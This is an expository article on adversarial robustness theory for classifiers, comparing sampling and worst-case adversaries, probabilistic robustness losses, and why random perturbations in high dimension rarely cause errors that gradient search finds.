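# Adversaries that sample perturbations instead of searching for the worst one, and what a learner can guarantee against them

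## What is an adversary that samples instead of searching?

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, such as "cat" or "dog" to a photograph. Neural networks are the most common classifiers today, and a change to the input that no person would notice can change the label they give. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) describes faint noise that misleads image-recognition systems and small stickers on traffic signs that mislead self-driving cars. Researchers in adversarial robustness try to build classifiers that keep giving the right label under such changes. Every result in the field depends on an assumption about where the changes come from.

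The usual assumption is a searching adversary, who goes through all the permitted changes and applies one that causes an error, if there is one. A sampling adversary is weaker and draws one permitted change at random, then applies it whether or not it causes an error. In *Probabilistically Robust PAC Learning*, Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022) worked out what a learner can and cannot achieve against a sampling adversary, which they named the "lazy adversary" in their May 2023 revision.

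### The order of play

Both adversaries act on a labelled input (x, y), where y is the correct label of x. A perturbation g is a function that turns one input into another, and G is the set of perturbations that the adversary may use. G might contain every shift of an image by up to five pixels, or every change that alters each pixel's brightness by at most some small amount. The classifier h receives g(x) in place of x, and it errs if h(g(x)) differs from y. Montasser instead describes a set of altered inputs around each x. Raman and colleagues proved that the two descriptions are equivalent.

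The sampling adversary has one more ingredient, a probability distribution μ over G, which fixes how likely each perturbation is.

| Stage | Searching adversary | Sampling adversary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | Fixes G | Fixes G and μ |
| Training | The learner receives examples and outputs h | The learner receives examples and outputs h |
| A test input (x, y) arrives | Examines h, x and y | Examines nothing |
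| Perturbation | Picks a g in G that makes h err, if one exists | Draws g from μ |

The searching adversary chooses its perturbation after h has been trained, whereas the sampling adversary must fix μ beforehand. It may pick an unfavourable μ, such as one that favours large shifts over small ones, but it cannot fit μ to h's mistakes. The learner may know G and μ and train with them in mind. Raman and colleagues also make the simplifying assumption that μ is the same for every input. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) starts from a more general definition, in which the distribution may vary with x.

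Suppose G contains 1,000 shifts of an image, μ makes them equally likely, and h gives the wrong label under exactly one of them. The searching adversary finds that shift and succeeds every time, while the sampling adversary succeeds on average once in 1,000 tries. If h gave the wrong label under 500 of the shifts, the searching adversary would still succeed every time, but the sampling adversary would succeed half the time. Search succeeds whenever at least one perturbation causes an error, whereas the success rate of sampling is the total probability under μ of all the perturbations that do.

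The gap is even wider when G is continuous, for example when a shift can be any fraction of a pixel. A single point then has probability zero under a distribution such as the uniform one. Raman and colleagues point out that a classifier can fail on infinitely many isolated perturbations of every input and still be correct with probability one against a sampling adversary. A searching adversary can make the same classifier fail on every input.

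The sampling adversary does without three things that a real attacker would want. First, it does not use the classifier. Search usually requires a purpose-built attack algorithm, and *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* notes that these algorithms often need the model's gradients, the derivatives that show which small changes to the input raise the error fastest. A sampler needs only a random number generator. Second, it does not use the results of earlier draws. If a shift three pixels to the left caused an error before, that shift is no more likely to be drawn now. Third, it gets only one draw per input. If that draw leaves the label correct, the attack has failed, whereas a stronger opponent could keep drawing until something worked.

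"Adversary" is therefore a loose term for something that only samples perturbations. Camera shake, dust on a lens and a badly aligned scanner behave roughly this way, unlike a person trying to get past a spam filter.

### What it means to learn

Researchers use a few concepts from statistical learning theory to prove guarantees about either adversary. We can introduce most of these concepts with one toy problem, which is to decide from a temperature reading whether a patient has a fever.

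A hypothesis class is the set of classifiers that a learner may consider. Here it could be all rules of the form "fever if the reading is at least t". In practice it is more often all neural networks of a given shape, which differ only in their weights.

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how flexible such a class is. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. The fever rules can label any single reading either way, by putting t below or above it. But given two different readings, such as 37 and 39 degrees, no fever rule calls the lower one a fever and the higher one healthy. So the VC dimension is 1. If a class can label arbitrarily large sets in every possible way, its VC dimension is infinite.

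Empirical risk minimisation, the most obvious way to learn, selects the classifier in the class with the lowest average loss on the training examples. For the fever rules, it tries the possible values of t and keeps one that misjudges the fewest training patients.

In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the learner does not know the distribution its examples come from. With probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of training examples, it must output a classifier whose error on new examples is within ε of the lowest error in the class. If the best value of t misjudges 4% of all patients, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, then the learner's rule may misjudge at most 5% of patients, and the learner may miss that target on at most one in twenty of the training sets it could have received. A class is PAC learnable if some learner can meet this requirement for every positive ε and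 δ, and for every distribution, with a finite number of examples.

That number is the sample complexity, the fewest examples with which some learner meets the demand on every distribution. For the fever rules, it is at most 300 patients when ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, provided some threshold sorts all patients correctly. Suppose the learner sets t at the lowest reading among the feverish patients in its sample. It can then err only on feverish patients with readings below t. For the error to exceed 1%, no training patient can come from the 1% of the population just above the true threshold. With m patients, the probability of that is at most 0.99 to the power m, however temperatures vary in the population. At m = 300 this is 0.049, just under 5%.

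A proper learner must output a member of its hypothesis class, while an improper learner may output any classifier. For example, suppose each rule in the class flags the readings within one interval. Three such rules flag the readings from 0 to 10, from 0 to 2, and from 8 to 10. Their majority vote flags 0 to 2 and 8 to 10 but nothing in between. No single interval can do this, so a learner that outputs the vote is improper.

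In ordinary learning, without perturbations, the distinction between proper and improper learners hardly matters. A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and empirical risk minimisation, which is proper, will learn it. Montasser's thesis shows that against a searching adversary, no proper learner can robustly learn some classes of finite VC dimension, however many examples it gets. The thesis also gives an improper learner that succeeds on these classes by training several models on chosen subsets of the data and taking their majority vote. This is a problem in practice because adversarial training, the standard defence, picks one network from a class and so is proper. Raman and colleagues investigate whether proper learning becomes possible again when the adversary only samples.

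### Where the idea comes from

Random perturbations were first used in machine learning to help the learner. In *Using additive noise in back-propagation training*, Holmstrom and Koistinen (1992) discussed adding noise to training examples so that a network would do better on new data. In *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise*, Koistinen and Holmstrom described the method for classifiers, which is to pick a training example at random, add a random vector to the input, and keep the label. They tried it on an artificial two-class problem where the best possible error rate was 11.6%. With 44 original examples, ordinary training gave an average error of 28.1%, and training on ten times as many noisy copies gave 18.9%. They warned that the amount of noise "cannot be selected blindly". They added noise to reduce overfitting and did not consider an adversary.

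The idea of demanding success in most cases instead of all of them is older, and comes from operations research. A chance constraint, which dates from the late 1950s, requires a condition to hold with at least a stated probability: a warehouse must meet demand on 95% of days, say, where a guarantee for every conceivable day would need unlimited stock. Control engineers later turned this into a sampling method. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, consider a design that should satisfy one constraint for every possible state of an uncertain system, which usually means infinitely many constraints. The scenario approach draws N of them at random and ignores the rest. If the problem is convex (roughly, if it has no false optima in which a solver could get stuck) and has d design variables, then

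N ≥ (2/v) · (ln(1/β) + d)

samples ensure, with probability at least 1 − β, that the design violates at most a fraction v of all the constraints, including those nobody looked at. In their example a controller has to suppress noise in a system with uncertain parameters. With d = 3, v = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, the formula gives 5,206 samples. The price of near-certainty is low, because β enters only through its logarithm. But the theorem needs convexity, and training a neural network is not a convex problem, so machine learning could borrow the attitude from control and not the guarantee.

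Smoothed analysis, from the theory of algorithms, is a more loosely related idea. In *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, Spielman and Teng (2004) set out to explain why the simplex method, a standard algorithm for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints, is fast in practice even though contrived inputs make it take exponential time. They let an opponent choose the worst input, then add a little Gaussian noise to it themselves and measure the expected running time. For a version of the simplex method, that time grows only polynomially in the size of the problem and in 1/σ, where σ is the relative size of the noise. The bad inputs are so isolated that a small random change usually turns them into easier ones. Here the noise helps the algorithm, whereas the sampling adversary uses noise as the attack, but both analyses rely on the bad cases taking up very little of the space of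 inputs.

The sampling threat appeared under several names in work on neural networks. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) credits Webb and colleagues (2018) with the statistical framework still in use, which measures the probability that a randomly perturbed input gives some wrong class a score at least as high as the right one. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, used the term "probabilistic robustness" for something slightly different. They require that, for most pairs of nearby inputs drawn from the distribution of real inputs, the network's outputs are also close. This definition assesses the network as a whole rather than at each input, and they had not yet tried their algorithm for checking it on real networks.

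Later theory builds on the definition that Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) gave in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*. They put a distribution over the perturbations around each input and count the input as robust if the probability of error is at most a chosen tolerance ρ. They cite noise training, chance constraints, the scenario approach and smoothed analysis as forerunners, and they take from the last three the premise that a few rare events cause most of the difficulty in worst-case problems. Raman and colleagues then extended the definition from vectors of numbers to inputs of any kind, and from added noise to arbitrary perturbation functions.

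### Is the searching adversary too strong?

Raman and colleagues justify the weaker model by saying that a searching adversary may be too strong and unnatural, especially in high dimension, where an input such as an image consists of thousands of numbers. The claim that it is too strong and the claim that it is unnatural need different evidence.

Whether search is unnatural depends on who or what perturbs the input. Mangal and colleagues limit their case to non-malicious settings, where a failure on a very improbable input may be acceptable, and they grant that the worst-case requirement might make sense under certain threat models. *PRBench* (2025) makes a broader claim, describing the probabilistic view as acknowledged to be more practical because many applications only need to keep the risk below some threshold. That argument is reasonable for a camera in the rain but weak for a malware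 detector, because attackers deliberately search for inputs that evade it.

Whether search is too strong in high dimension depends on how much of G the harmful perturbations occupy. Robey and colleagues cite earlier theory and experiments suggesting that most adversarial examples lie in regions of very small volume. If so, a learner that guards against every perturbation gives up accuracy to prevent events that would almost never happen by chance. But a guarantee against random perturbations then gives less assurance against deliberate ones, because an attacker with access to the gradients can search for these regions. Their volume can be calculated for simple classifiers and estimated for trained networks.

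## How is the learner's failure scored?

Against a sampling adversary, a classifier h fails on a labelled input (x, y) with some probability between 0 and 1. This is the sampled failure probability, or p for short:

p = P(h(g(x)) ≠ y), with g drawn from μ.

A learner needs a loss, a number for each input that it can average over all inputs and try to minimize. There are several ways to turn p into a loss, and they can rank the same two classifiers differently.

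### Four losses

The simplest score is p itself. Its average over inputs is the overall probability that the adversary succeeds, which *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* calls "probabilistic vulnerability".

The threshold loss, which Robey and colleagues introduced, is 1 if p is above the tolerance ρ and 0 otherwise. With ρ = 0.01, the loss is 0 if at most 1% of an input's perturbations cause an error. The ramp loss is p/ρ, capped at 1. The worst-case loss, used for the searching adversary, is 1 if any perturbation in G causes an error, however improbable that perturbation is.

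The table scores four inputs with ρ = 0.01. No perturbation at all causes an error on input A.

| Input | Failure probability p | Threshold loss | Ramp loss | Worst-case loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.005 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.156 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 |

The threshold loss never exceeds the ramp loss, which never exceeds the worst-case loss. If p is above ρ, all three equal 1. If p is positive but not above ρ, as for input B, the threshold loss is 0 and the ramp loss is at most 1. The worst-case loss is 1, because a positive probability of error means at least one perturbation causes an error. If p is 0, the threshold and ramp losses are 0, and the worst-case loss is at least 0. Averaging over inputs preserves this order, so a learner with a low average ramp loss has an average threshold loss at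 least as low.

The failure probability has no fixed place in this order. It never exceeds the ramp loss, but it is above the threshold loss for input B and below it for input D. Because of this, a low average can hide a few very fragile inputs. Suppose one classifier fails on 0.9% of the perturbations of every input. A second never fails on 99% of inputs but fails on 90% of the perturbations of the remaining 1%. Both have an average failure probability of 0.009. With ρ = 0.01, the threshold loss is 0 for the first classifier and 0.01 for the second. The ranking is reversed under both the ramp loss (0.9 for the first and 0.01 for the second) and the worst-case loss (1 and 0.01).

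A low enough average failure probability limits the number of fragile inputs. The threshold loss is never above p/ρ, so the share of inputs over the tolerance is at most the average divided by ρ. But the average has to be very low: using this bound to ensure that no more than 5% of inputs exceed a tolerance of 0.01 requires an average of 0.0005 or less.

*PRBench* reports the same gap for a ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Under uniform random noise of radius 0.03, the average failure probability was 2.4% on the images that the network classified correctly without noise. But 10.2% of those images failed on more than 1% of draws, and 5.0% failed on more than 10%. A gradient-based search for harmful perturbations reduced the network's accuracy to 0.0%.

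### The robust margin

For problems with two classes, p has another form that makes these losses easier to compare. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, label the classes −1 and +1. The product y·h(g(x)) is then +1 when h is right and −1 when it is wrong. Its average over draws from μ is

y·E[h(g(x))] = (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p.

They call this average the probabilistically robust margin. Solving for p gives p = (1 − margin)/2. A margin of 1 means that h is right with probability one, and a margin of −1 means that it is wrong with probability one. Inputs B, C and D have margins of 0.99, 0.96 and −0.2. (In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, "margin" means something else, the gap between the network's scores for a wrong class and the right one on a single perturbed input.)

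All the losses above except the worst-case loss are functions of the margin. The ramp loss is (1 − margin)/(2ρ), capped at 1. With ρ = 0.01, a change in the margin changes this loss by at most 50 times as much. An arbitrarily small change in the margin can move the threshold loss from 0 to 1, because it jumps when the margin drops below 0.98. This jump affects what a learner can guarantee. Raman and colleagues' framework also covers smoother functions, such as (1 − margin)², which equals 4p².

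### Losses with more than two values

So far each prediction has been right or wrong, which gives a loss of 0 or 1 for each perturbation. Engineers usually train networks on losses with a continuous range of values, such as cross-entropy, which grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct label. To extend the threshold loss to these losses, Robey and colleagues define the ρ-essential supremum, which is the smallest number u such that the loss exceeds u with probability at most ρ. In finance, the same quantity is called "value at risk".

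Suppose G contains 1,000 equally likely shifts, each giving a different loss, and ρ is 0.01. The ρ-essential supremum discards the ten largest losses and takes the eleventh. If the loss can only be 0 or 1, the supremum is 1 when more than ten shifts cause an error and 0 otherwise, which is the same as the threshold loss. The score is the same whether the network is slightly or wildly wrong on the ten discarded shifts.

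Lowering ρ makes the score stricter, because fewer perturbations can be discarded. At ρ = 0, the score equals the worst-case loss if there are 1,000 shifts, each with positive probability, because none can be discarded. The two can differ when the shifts form a continuous range. If h errs only on isolated shifts, the sampler has probability zero of drawing one, so the ρ-essential supremum of the 0–1 loss is 0 while the worst-case loss is 1. The same is true whenever h errs only on a set of perturbations to which μ gives probability zero (a "set of measure zero").

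At the other end, setting ρ = 1/2 makes the ρ-essential supremum a median of the loss. Robey and colleagues write that this gives back the average loss if μ is symmetric, as uniform and Gaussian noise are, but a symmetric μ does not guarantee that the mean and median of the loss agree. For example, if a shift is uniform between −1 and 1 and h errs whenever the shift exceeds 0.4, the average 0–1 loss is 0.3 and the median is 0. Raising ρ therefore need not lead to the average, though this mistake has little effect on their method because they are mainly interested in values of ρ close to zero.

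### Two other ways to go between average and worst case

Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case* (2021), use the L^q norm of the loss ℓ over perturbations:

(E[ℓ^q])^(1/q).

Raising the loss to the power q, averaging it over the perturbations, and taking the qth root gives the L^q norm of the loss, which weights large losses more heavily as q grows. At q = 1 the norm is the ordinary average, and as q goes to infinity it approaches the maximum, provided that the loss is smooth. The 0–1 loss is not smooth, and its L^q norm is p^(1/q), where p is the probability that a sampled perturbation causes an error. As q goes to infinity, this norm approaches 1 if p is positive but stays at 0 if p is 0, even if an isolated perturbation causes an error.

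The tilted loss uses an exponential instead of a power:

(1/t) · log E[e^(tℓ)].

The tilted loss approaches the average loss as the tilt parameter t goes to 0 and the maximum loss as t goes to infinity. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) applies tilting across training examples, to give more or less weight to those with high loss. Robey and colleagues discuss a version that applies it across the perturbations of one input.

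They object to both because q and t have no clear relationship to the robustness of the resulting classifier, which makes them hard to choose or interpret. For input C, where 2% of perturbations cause an error, the L^q norm with q = 10 is about 0.68 and the tilted loss with t = 10 is about 0.61, neither of which is close to 2%. An engineer could convert either value back to p for a single input with a 0–1 loss, but not after averaging over many inputs or switching to cross-entropy. A tolerance of ρ = 0.01 is easy to interpret directly, although Robey and colleagues grant that its meaning is clearest for the 0–1 loss.

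These losses also have practical problems. Robey and colleagues note that the tilted loss has unstable gradients in deep networks when t is large. The L^q norm is hard to estimate by plain sampling when q is large, because it depends mostly on rare perturbations with high loss. If p is 0.001, 100 random draws contain no errors about 90% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0, while the true value for q = 10 is about 0.5. Rice and colleagues address this with sampling that gradually favours high-loss perturbations, which takes more computation.

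### When the original input is misclassified

The threshold loss depends on how h classifies the perturbed copies of x, but may not depend on how h classifies x itself. If μ is uniform over a ball centred at x, then x has probability zero. As Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023) point out in *It Begins with a Boundary*, h then incurs no loss for misclassifying x as long as it classifies most perturbations of x correctly.

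Their example has two data points, one blue and one red. A sensible classifier draws a boundary between them and labels both correctly. A second classifier draws almost the same boundary but adds a thin red spike that covers the blue point. If the spike fills 0.5% of the ball around that point and ρ is 0.01, the blue point's failure probability is 0.005, which is below ρ, so its threshold loss is 0. Both classifiers therefore have a total loss of zero, although the second mislabels the blue point.

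Whether this is a defect depends on how inputs arrive. If the adversary perturbs every input with a draw from μ, the classifier receives the unperturbed blue point with probability zero, so the spike does very little harm. But most people who want robustness also want the classifier to be right on unperturbed inputs, and the threshold loss does not ensure that.

Bungert and colleagues correct the problem by adding up two kinds of failure:

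corrected risk = P(h(x) ≠ y) + P(h(x) = y and p > ρ).

The term P(h(x) ≠ y) is the standard error, the share of inputs that h misclassifies without any perturbation. The other term, called the probabilistic perimeter, is the share of inputs that h classifies correctly but whose failure probability is above ρ. No input can count towards both terms, so each input contributes 0 or 1. The corrected loss for one input is therefore the larger of its standard loss and its threshold loss. In the two-point example, the classifier with the spike now has a risk of 0.5 and the sensible one still has a risk of 0.

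The word "perimeter" comes from geometry. Small perturbations can make a correctly classified input fail only if it lies close to the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. A longer boundary through densely populated regions puts more inputs at risk. Bungert and colleagues proved that for smooth boundaries and suitable noise, the perimeter term divided by the noise radius approaches a weighted length of the boundary as the radius shrinks. For uniform noise in a ball and ρ of 1/2 or more, this limit is zero, because a correctly classified point beside a nearly flat boundary has at most about half of its ball on the wrong side, so its failure probability does not exceed the tolerance. Replacing the threshold with the ramp fixes this, because the ramp also penalizes smaller failure probabilities.

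Bungert and colleagues also checked whether misclassified points with mostly correct neighbours occur in real data. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10 with Robey and colleagues' method and ρ = 0.01, and drew 100 perturbations of every image that it misclassified. For the vast majority of these images, all 100 perturbed copies were still misclassified. Among the others, the proportion of correctly classified copies took almost every value, including very high ones. Training on the corrected risk did not clearly reduce the number of such images. Bungert and colleagues attribute this gap between theory and practice to estimating a high-dimensional average from a limited number of samples. Their theorem is also rather narrow. It concerns exact minimisers in the limiting case ρ = 0, and rules out only misclassified inputs whose perturbations are correct with probability one, so an image with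 99 correct copies out of 100 does not contradict it.

*PRBench* leaves misclassified inputs out of its robustness scores. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, and 81 of those are within the tolerance. It misclassifies the other ten, but classifies almost all perturbations of two of them correctly. The score is 83 out of 100 under the original definition, 81 out of 100 under the corrected one, and 81 out of 90 in *PRBench*. Changing only the denominator therefore raises the score from 81% to 90%.

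Robey and colleagues' definition compares each prediction with the true label, so a prediction that stays wrong under noise counts as a failure. *PRBench* criticises their code for counting misclassified images, arguing that such a prediction is not meaningfully robust. That criticism would apply to a score that checks only whether the label stays the same. The definition instead wrongly gives credit to inputs like the blue point, which is misclassified but surrounded by correct predictions.

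### Between ordinary and adversarial training

Robey and colleagues wanted ρ to set the balance between accuracy on unperturbed data and robustness to the worst perturbation. Ordinary training, which minimises the standard error, would be at one end and adversarial training at the other. Bungert and colleagues tested this idea with the ramp loss, letting ρ take any positive value, including values above 1.

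As ρ approaches 0, the lowest achievable risk approaches the lowest achievable worst-case risk, with or without the correction. This holds under mild conditions, including that the noise reaches every part of the ball and that the learner may choose any measurable classifier. At ρ = 1, the uncorrected ramp loss equals p, the average loss under noise. As ρ grows further, this loss shrinks towards zero for every classifier, so no value of ρ turns it into the standard error. In the corrected version, only the perimeter term shrinks and the standard error remains, so the corrected risk moves from adversarial training to ordinary training as ρ grows.

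Even so, matching the lowest risk does not guarantee the same classifier. Bungert and colleagues place three points on a line and use uniform noise that reaches ε in either direction. The left point has label 0 and 40% of the probability, the middle one has label 0 and 20%, and the right one has label 1 and 40%. The left and middle points are less than ε apart. The noise ranges of the middle and right points overlap, but those of the left and right points do not.

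One classifier assigns label 1 to everything within ε of the right point and to the exact location of the middle point. In the limit ρ = 0, its corrected risk is 0.2, the lowest possible value, because it gets only the middle point wrong. The left point adds nothing to this risk, since a random draw has probability zero of landing exactly on the middle point. A searching adversary can move the left point there, which raises the classifier's worst-case risk to 0.6, even though the lowest achievable worst-case risk is also 0.2.

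Bungert and colleagues close this gap by mixing the data distribution into the noise. With probability one half, the perturbation is uniform over the ball around x. Otherwise, it moves x to a location drawn from the real inputs within that ball. Locations where real inputs occur with positive probability then have a positive probability of being drawn. Any limit of the best classifiers as ρ approaches 0 is then also a best classifier against an adversary that searches for the worst perturbation, up to differences that have probability zero under both the data and the noise.

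### Does a best classifier exist?

Bungert and colleagues proved that some classifier attains the lowest possible risk under the ramp loss, with or without the correction. Without such a proof, the risk could keep falling as a learner tries better classifiers and never reach its lower limit, just as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on never reach 0. The proof covers any score that is a concave, non-decreasing function of p, meaning that it never falls as p increases and its slope never gets steeper. The ramp is one such function, and for 0–1 losses it equals the conditional value at risk, which Robey and colleagues minimise in training. The proof does not cover the threshold, which is flat and then jumps, so it is not concave.

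Another two-point example shows why the jump causes trouble. The points have opposite labels and overlapping noise balls, and the tolerance ρ is 0.9 times the share of each ball that lies in the overlap. A classifier can divide the overlap into stripes, giving about half of it to each label. Each point then has a failure probability of about 0.56ρ, so the threshold loss is zero. The stripes can be made arbitrarily fine without changing this, and in the limit they average out to a value of 0.5 everywhere in the overlap.

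That limit is a soft classifier, which gives each input a number between 0 and 1 instead of the definite label a hard classifier gives. One can convert it to a hard classifier by assigning label 1 to every input whose value is above some cutoff. But the value is the same throughout the overlap, so any cutoff gives the whole overlap one label. The point with the other label then fails with probability about 1.11ρ, which exceeds the tolerance, and the average threshold loss rises from 0 to 0.5.

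With the ramp loss the same cut does no harm. The grey classifier costs about 0.56 for each point. After the cut, one point costs 1 and the other costs 0, for an average of 0.5. Concavity guarantees something similar in general: if one cuts a soft classifier at a random level, the expected ramp loss is no higher than that of the soft classifier, so at least one cut is as good as the original. Bungert and colleagues therefore find a best soft classifier and cut it to obtain a best hard one. (The corrected risk needs a longer argument along the same lines.)

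The striped example shows only that this method of proof fails. It does not rule out a best hard classifier for the threshold loss, since the stripes themselves achieve zero loss, the lowest possible. Morris and Murray (2024), in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, still listed existence as unproved for both the original and corrected threshold versions. Robey and colleagues found an explicit solution in one special case, for linear classifiers and data from a mixture of normal distributions. For soft classifiers, Bungert and colleagues proved that a best one exists even with the threshold, provided that the hypothesis class contains its own limits in a suitable sense. Their result covers suitable classes of neural networks, which output probabilities before these are converted into labels.

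## Why does high dimension separate random perturbations from the worst one?

A linear classifier multiplies each of the d numbers in an input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cutoff. Its decision boundary is flat, like a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. We can scale the weights and cutoff so that the gap between the total and the cutoff equals the input's distance from the boundary. Suppose the perturbation set G is the ball of all changes with Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared components) at most ε, and μ is uniform over G.

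A searching adversary moves the input straight towards the boundary, which changes the score by the full ε. A random perturbation moves it mostly parallel to the boundary. The squares of the perturbation's d components add up to at most ε², and no direction is favoured, so each square averages at most ε²/d. The component towards the boundary is therefore typically about ε/√d in size. Nearly all random perturbations are almost ε long, since in 3,072 dimensions 99.97% of the volume of a ball of radius ε lies in the outermost 0.26% of its radius. The small component is therefore due to the perturbation's direction, not its length.

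A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, like those in CIFAR-10, has 3,072 numbers, so a random perturbation typically changes the score by ε/√3,072, or about 0.018ε. This change is approximately normal, so it exceeds 2.33 standard deviations with probability of about 1%. An image must therefore be about 0.042ε from the boundary to keep the sampled failure probability at or below 1%, but more than ε away to resist a searching adversary. The table gives the required distance for other dimensions and tolerances.

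| Numbers in the input | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.000001 | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.88ε | 0.999ε | ε |
| 3,072 (32 × 32 colour image) | 0.042ε | 0.086ε | ε |
| 150,528 (224 × 224 colour image) | 0.006ε | 0.012ε | ε |

The distance required for random perturbations is nearly the same as for the worst one in three dimensions, but the two differ by a factor of 24 in 3,072 dimensions. Making the tolerance 10,000 times stricter only doubles the distance required for random perturbations.

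Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved a bound that holds in every dimension. If a flat boundary lies at distance r from the input, the sampled failure probability is at most

½ · (1 − r²/ε²)^(d/2).

For r = 0.1ε and d = 3,072, this is about one in ten million. A tester who drew a million perturbations would probably see no errors, even though an error exists at a tenth of the radius.

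### What robustness costs with two Gaussian classes

Robey and colleagues used the same geometry to compare the best achievable robust risk with the best achievable standard error. In their model, a share π of inputs has label +1 and the rest have label −1. Inputs with label +1 are normally distributed around a point a, and inputs with label −1 around −a, with variance 1 in every direction. The noise is uniform over a ball of radius ε, which is smaller than the length ‖a‖. Without noise, the classifier with the lowest error is

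h(x) = sign(x·a − q/2), where q = ln((1 − π)/π).

Their Proposition 4.1 gives the best linear classifier under the threshold loss, for any ρ from 0 to 1/2:

h(x) = sign(x·a·(1 − v_ρ/‖a‖) − q/2).

Here v_ρ comes from slicing the noise ball with a flat cut. It is the distance from the centre of the ball to the cut that removes a cap containing a share ρ of the volume. A cut through the centre removes half, so v_ρ = 0 at ρ = 1/2. At ρ = 0 the cut only touches the surface and v_ρ = ε. For any fixed ρ in between, and large d,

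v_ρ ≈ ε · Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ)/√d,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ρ. At ρ = 0.01 it is the 2.33 used above.

The proof reduces the problem to ordinary classification between two normal classes, for which the best classifier is a textbook result. An input has a threshold loss of 1 if it is on the wrong side of the boundary or less than v_ρ from it. Requiring this margin has the same effect on the loss as moving both class centres towards the boundary by v_ρ.

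The second part of the proposition bounds the gap between the lowest threshold risk of a linear classifier and the lowest standard error. For every fixed ρ above 0, the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d as the dimension d grows. At ρ = 0, where the threshold loss amounts to the worst-case loss in this model, the gap does not vanish. Suppose the classes are equally common, ‖a‖ = 2, ε = 1 and d = 3,072. The lowest standard error is then 2.3%, the lowest threshold risk at ρ = 0.01 is 2.5%, and the lowest worst-case risk is 15.9%.

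When the classes are equally common, these numbers differ only because the scoring gets harsher, not because the learner gives up accuracy. In that case q is 0 and the same classifier is best for all three goals, so its standard error is 2.3% whichever goal the learner chose. The best classifiers differ when one class is rarer. If 20% of inputs have label +1, the classifier that is best against search moves its boundary further into the rarer class, which raises standard error from 1.7% to 2.2%. The boundary of the best classifier for ρ = 0.01 hardly moves.

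The result also requires ε to stay fixed as d grows. Many experiments, including those by Robey and colleagues on images, instead limit the change to each pixel. The longest permitted perturbation then grows with √d, which cancels the 1/√d in the formula, so the value it gives need not vanish. Sutton and colleagues give the same warning about their bounds.

The jump at ρ = 0 exists only in the limit of infinite dimension. For any particular d, the required distance v_ρ rises continuously to ε as ρ falls to 0, but it stays well below ε until ρ is extremely small. When d = 3,072, v_ρ reaches half of ε only once ρ is below about 10⁻¹⁹².

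Robey and colleagues proved a similar result for linear regression. Neither result covers neural networks, because both assume a linear model and a known, perfectly round distribution of inputs. They also describe the best possible model, which training may not find. A network's decision boundary can bend around an input and approach it from many sides, in which case random noise would cross the boundary far more often.

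### Curved boundaries and uneven noise

The √d factor is older than probabilistic robustness. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied how far one must move in a random direction before the label changes. For linear classifiers, this distance is about √d times the distance to the nearest error, although the constants in their bounds are loose for a single direction.

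They also studied an adversary between the one who samples at random and the one who finds the worst case. This adversary draws a random subspace of m dimensions and searches inside it for the shortest harmful perturbation, which is about √(d/m) times as long as the worst-case one. A small amount of search therefore removes most of the protection that high dimension gives. For a 224 by 224 colour image, a perturbation in a random direction must be about 388 times as long as the worst-case one, but an adversary who can search 1% of the dimensions needs one only ten times as long.

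Fawzi and colleagues extended both results to curved boundaries with small curvature. They measure curvature by fitting balls against the boundary from either side. If larger balls fit everywhere, the boundary is flatter. The condition is strict. For a single random direction in 3,072 dimensions, the balls must have a radius more than 15,000 times the input's distance from the boundary. The √d factor may still hold for boundaries that don't meet this condition.

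They tested this on four image classifiers of the time, including VGG-19 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by measuring the shortest harmful perturbation in random subspaces. The measured lengths averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. But the smallest subspace contained 1% of the dimensions, so the comparison supports the √(d/m) rule for partly random adversaries better than it supports the √d rule for purely random ones.

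Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, considered several kinds of noise other than uniform noise over a Euclidean ball, including noise that changes every pixel independently within a fixed range. For a linear classifier with randomly chosen weights, the gap between random and worst-case noise is still of order √d. If the classifier uses only one pixel, the gap disappears because the problem is then one-dimensional. Their formula for Gaussian noise shows that the gap also shrinks when the noise is strongest in the direction the classifier relies on.

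A large d separates random perturbations from the worst one only if both the noise and the classifier's weights spread over many directions. For example, there are only 121 ways to shift an image by up to five whole pixels along each axis, however many pixels the image has. If one of these shifts causes an error, a uniform sampler finds it about once in 121 draws.

Sutton and colleagues later compared random and adversarial perturbations on pretrained ResNet50 and VGG19 networks, using ImageNet photographs. A gradient-based search found a harmful perturbation for 94.2% of the images with ResNet50 and 97.1% with VGG19. For each of these images, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was ten times the size of the smallest harmful perturbation they had found. At least one draw caused an error for only 2.5% of the images with ResNet50 and 1.4% with VGG19.

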